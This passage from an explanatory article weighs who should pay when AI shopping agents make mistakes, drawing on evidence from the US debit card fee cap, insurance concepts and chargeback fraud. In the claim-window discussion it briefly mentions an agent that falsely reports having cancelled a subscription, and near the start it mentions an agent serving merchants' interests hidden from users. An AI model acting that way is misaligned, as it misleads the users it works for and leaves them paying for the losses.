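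Merchants could pay that 0.6% instead. If agents brought a shop a tenth of its sales and the shop spread the commission over all its prices, every customer would pay about six cents more per $100. Users could lose more if agents made worse choices for them. Wagman warns that once a platform earns money from merchants, its agent has a conflict of interest that the user can't see. She compares it to that of brokers and financial advisers, whom regulators require to disclose their interests and act in their clients' best interests.

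Costs that don't appear on a bill are the hardest for users to compare. If confirming a purchase takes half a minute, 20 confirmations a month take ten minutes, worth $3 at $18 an hour. Blocking a category of purchases, such as flights, could cost a frequent traveller far more and make no difference to someone who buys only groceries.

According to Constantin, OpenAI currently charges for ChatGPT Wallet only through subscriptions and takes no cut of purchases. The protections it advertises are those of the user's own card, so the subscription price doesn't cover compensation from OpenAI for a badly chosen purchase.

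### What happened when the US capped debit card fees

The US cap on debit card fees offers some evidence on how companies pass on costs. The cap took effect in October 2011 and cut the interchange fee that a large bank received on an average purchase from about 43 cents to 24. Losing income on every purchase should affect a bank's prices much as a new cost would. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets were exempt, so economists could compare them with the banks the cap covered.

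Manuszak and Wozniak (2017), in *The Impact of Price Controls in Two-sided Markets*, compared prices at capped and exempt banks before and after the cap. They also checked savings accounts, which rarely come with a debit card, in case something else had made large banks raise their prices. After the cap, 30.0% of the capped banks' non-interest current accounts had no monthly fee, compared with an estimated 65.2% without it. Average monthly fees rose by $1.34 on non-interest accounts and $2.02 on accounts that paid interest. Capped banks also raised the balance needed to avoid a fee by 50% to 55%.

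Exempt banks raised their prices too, especially where they competed with capped banks. Manuszak and Wozniak estimate that full exposure to this competition would have cut the exempt banks' share of free accounts by about 15 percentage points. The exempt banks had lost no fee income, so this is the same effect as the rival's 95-cent increase.

Customers bore only part of the cost. Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2019), in *Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets*, estimated that banks lost $5.5 billion a year and recovered 42% of it through account fees. In an earlier version, they concluded that banks recovered all of it, so the exact share is uncertain.

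Mukharlyamov and Sarin also studied whether merchants passed on their savings. They compared daily petrol prices in areas where the cap saved filling stations a lot with prices in areas where it saved them little. The stations passed on at most 28% of the savings. The estimates below apply this limit to all merchants.

| Annual effect, $ billion | Banks | Merchants | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
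| Interchange fees | −5.5 | +5.5 | |
| Account fees | +2.3 | | −2.3 |
| Shop prices | | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Petrol stations received only about 15% of the savings, and other shops may have behaved differently. In the published version, *Price regulation in two-sided markets*, Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2025) add that faster adoption of credit cards, which carry higher fees, probably reduced or eliminated the merchants' savings.

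A survey of merchants supports the same conclusion, but is weaker evidence. In *The Impact of the Durbin Amendment on Merchants*, Wang, Schwartz and Mitchell (2014) asked them how the cap had affected their costs and prices. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 75% reported no price change, 23% had raised prices and 2% had cut them. The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Unanticipated Costs and Consequences of Federal Reserve Regulation* (2025) gives similar figures.

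The 2% looks less damning given that most merchants had no savings to pass on. *Should Credit Card Fees Be Regulated?* (Mullen, 2025) reports that two-thirds of merchants saw little or no change in their costs, and fewer than 10% saw a decrease. About a quarter saw their costs rise, because card networks had previously charged less for small purchases and now raised those fees to the cap. Most of these merchants raised their prices.

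These results suggest that users of AI agents would bear a substantial part of the cost, though not necessarily all of it, and that much of their share might not appear as a higher advertised price. Manuszak and Wozniak explain that banks have the most reason to raise the charges that customers are least sensitive to. Banks also have a reason to keep the account cheap, because account holders buy other products. An AI company that sells many services through one subscription could similarly keep the price at $20 and tighten the agent's spending limits.

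The new account fees fell disproportionately on low-income customers, who couldn't keep the minimum balance needed to avoid them. A protection charge could have a similar effect if an AI provider waived it for users on expensive plans.

Such offsetting isn't inevitable. Mukharlyamov and Sarin cite research on a 2009 law that restricted credit card penalty fees and other charges customers tended to overlook. The research found that the law saved borrowers nearly $12 billion a year, and found no sign that banks had raised other prices in response. The debit card comparison is also limited because the cap gave bank customers nothing new, whereas an AI provider's users would get a promise of compensation in return for the higher price.

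### Users who stop checking

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. In the earlier example, one $60 purchase in 100 goes wrong, at a cost of $24. Suppose that reading the confirmation takes 15 cents' worth of the user's time and catches three-quarters of the mistakes. Reading it saves an unprotected user an average of 18 cents per purchase, slightly more than the time is worth. A user who will get a full refund has no such saving and may approve every order unread. If users do this, the provider faces four times as many claims as it would if they read every confirmation.

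Users who ignore the confirmation for an ordinary purchase, such as a coat, don't waste much money, because the provider pays an extra 18 cents and the user saves half a minute, worth 15 cents. Ignoring the confirmation for a nonrefundable $400 plane ticket saves the user the same half minute but costs the provider an average of $3. A provider should therefore worry more about users who ignore confirmations for plane tickets.

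### Users who expect to make claims

Adverse selection happens when the people with the highest expected losses are the most likely to buy cover. Suppose a provider has 90 occasional shoppers who would each claim an average of $2 a month, and ten traders who would each claim $40 because their agents buy and resell concert tickets all day. The average across all 100 users is $5.80 a month, so the provider offers a protection tier for $6.

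The traders have an obvious reason to buy the refund coverage, but most of the shoppers would be paying $6 for $2 of expected refunds. If only the traders join, the provider collects $60 and pays out $400. It would have to charge more than $40 to break even, and no sensible occasional shopper would pay that. This can happen even if the traders are careful and honest, because they use the agent more and know it.

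Including protection in every subscription keeps the shoppers in the insured pool, but each shopper then pays $3.80 more than their own claims cost. They might move to a cheaper provider with no protection unless the law requires all providers to offer it. Charging by purchase and risk would be fairer. The Agentic Risk Standard of Hua and colleagues makes cover optional but prices each job separately, which would limit adverse selection as long as the underwriter can tell risky jobs from safe ones.

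### False claims

Some users would also claim for purchases they wanted. When customers dispute their own legitimate purchases, the card industry calls it friendly fraud or first-party misuse. These terms are unfair to some customers, because they can include people who honestly don't recognise a charge on their statement.

Estimates vary widely, and most come from companies that sell fraud or dispute services:

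- Merchants attribute 17% of fraudulent disputes to first-party misuse, or 21% in North America, according to Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), which two Visa businesses produced with the Merchant Risk Council, an industry association.
- Another Visa report puts it at 14% of the chargebacks that financial institutions initiate and 21% of those that merchants receive.
- Chargebacks911 puts it at 43.8% of all chargebacks, based on more than 250 merchants, according to Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026).

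The first and third figures are hard to compare because the first is a share of fraudulent disputes and the third is a share of all chargebacks, which include complaints about goods. Merchants also often can't tell whether a particular customer is lying.

The payments company emerchantpay estimates that British consumers received £3.5 billion through friendly fraud in a year, according to Financial IT's *£3.5Bn Claimed by Friendly Fraudsters Over 12 Months* (2026). It reports that 7.9 million people made such claims and 6.5 million received money, with an average refund of £441. But 6.5 million refunds of £441 come to only £2.9 billion, so the £3.5 billion figure seems to include people whose claims failed.

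The incentives to dispute payments are clearer than the totals. Apgar found that cardholders win nine out of ten disputes and go straight to their bank in three-quarters of them. One in five financial institutions doesn't track how often each customer disputes a payment, usually for fear of inconveniencing customers. Merchants in Visa's 2026 survey put the average cost of resolving a false claim at $82, so resolving one over a $60 coat could cost more than the coat.

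Agents give dishonest customers a new excuse. In CXM's *When AI Starts Shopping for Us, Who Pays for the Mistakes?*, Jeff Otto of Riskified mentions a genuine customer who claims that "their AI assistant made a mistake". Even a low rate of false claims would be expensive. If one user in 50 made a false $60 claim each month and kept the goods, these claims would add $1.20 per user to the $4.80 of genuine losses in the earlier example.

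### What claim limits cost the user

Providers can discourage carelessness and false claims by limiting what they pay, but every limit also removes protection from honest users.

A deductible is the part of each loss that the user bears. With a $10 deductible, a user who lost $24 on a coat would get back $14, and one who lost $400 on a ticket would get back $390. That saves the provider money on small claims but does little to make people read confirmations. In the example above, the deductible would have to reach $20 to make reading the coat order worth 15 cents of the user's time, which would leave only $4 of protection. Making the user bear 10% of each loss works better for expensive purchases. The user would bear $40 of the loss on a $400 ticket, enough to make half a minute of reading worthwhile.

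If the provider capped its payments at $500 per claim, it would cover the ticket but leave Wagman's family up to $4,500 short on a $5,000 holiday. A cap on the provider's total payments is riskier for users because what each one gets depends on how many others claim. If a faulty update made agents buy 100,000 wrong tickets at $400 each, and the provider had capped its total at $10 million, each user would get $100.

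A claim window, or deadline for filing claims, helps the provider investigate while records still exist and budget for what it owes. But a family whose agent books a hotel in January may not discover until July that it is nowhere near the beach. A 30-day window would be reasonable for a coat, while for travel the window should start on the day of the trip. Someone whose agent falsely reported cancelling a subscription needs time to notice the next charge.

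Logs are the best defence against false claims, since a user who typed "size 8" can't easily claim to have asked for size 10. They can also prove an honest claim. But users give up some privacy, because a useful log may include conversations about health, money or children. A provider that refuses to pay without a complete log also shifts the risk of missing records to the user, even if its software failed to save them. It would be fairer to presume that the user is right when the provider has lost the log.

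Providers could also track repeat claimants, as Apgar recommends for card issuers. They would need to count claims per purchase, or they might treat an honest user who buys 35 things a month as more suspicious than a dishonest one who buys two.

### Compulsory insurance or a useful price

Critics could object that provider liability only forces users to buy insurance. If the provider passes on the full cost, users in the earlier example pay $7.24 a month for an average of $4.80 in compensation, and the rest goes on claims handling and the loading. Users who check every order carefully get even less back, and nobody can decline the cover and accept the risk.

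One reply is that liability makes prices reflect how safe each agent is. Without it, an agent that makes ten times as many mistakes as another may cost the same, because its users pay for the extra mistakes. In the earlier comparison of two providers, full refunds cost the careless provider $15 more per user each month than the careful one, a difference users should notice on a $20 subscription.

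This reply holds only under fairly strict conditions. Both providers must cover the same kinds of mistakes, or one may be cheaper only because it excludes more. Their users must also be similar, since a careful provider with many ticket traders could pay more claims than a careless one that mostly serves grocery shoppers. The cost must also show up visibly in the price. If each provider passed on only half, the $15 gap would shrink to $7.50, and it could disappear entirely if they folded the cost into a larger bundle or tightened spending limits instead. For example, American bank customers couldn't have worked out the cost of debit card fraud from a higher minimum balance.

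Regulators could make the comparison easier by publishing each provider's claims per $100 spent, separately for groceries, travel and other kinds of purchase. The Federal Reserve already publishes debit card fraud losses in a similar form, though not for individual banks.

But liability can improve agents even if users never compare prices, because the provider keeps part of whatever it saves by preventing mistakes. The first provider in this section earned $6.4 million a month when claims cost $4 per subscriber. If it halved that cost, its most profitable price would fall to $21 and its profit would rise to $8.1 million a month, so it would gain from any prevention work that cost less than $1.7 million a month. A provider would gain much less from the same work if its users had bought their own insurance, or if it was liable but its insurer charged every company the same premium.
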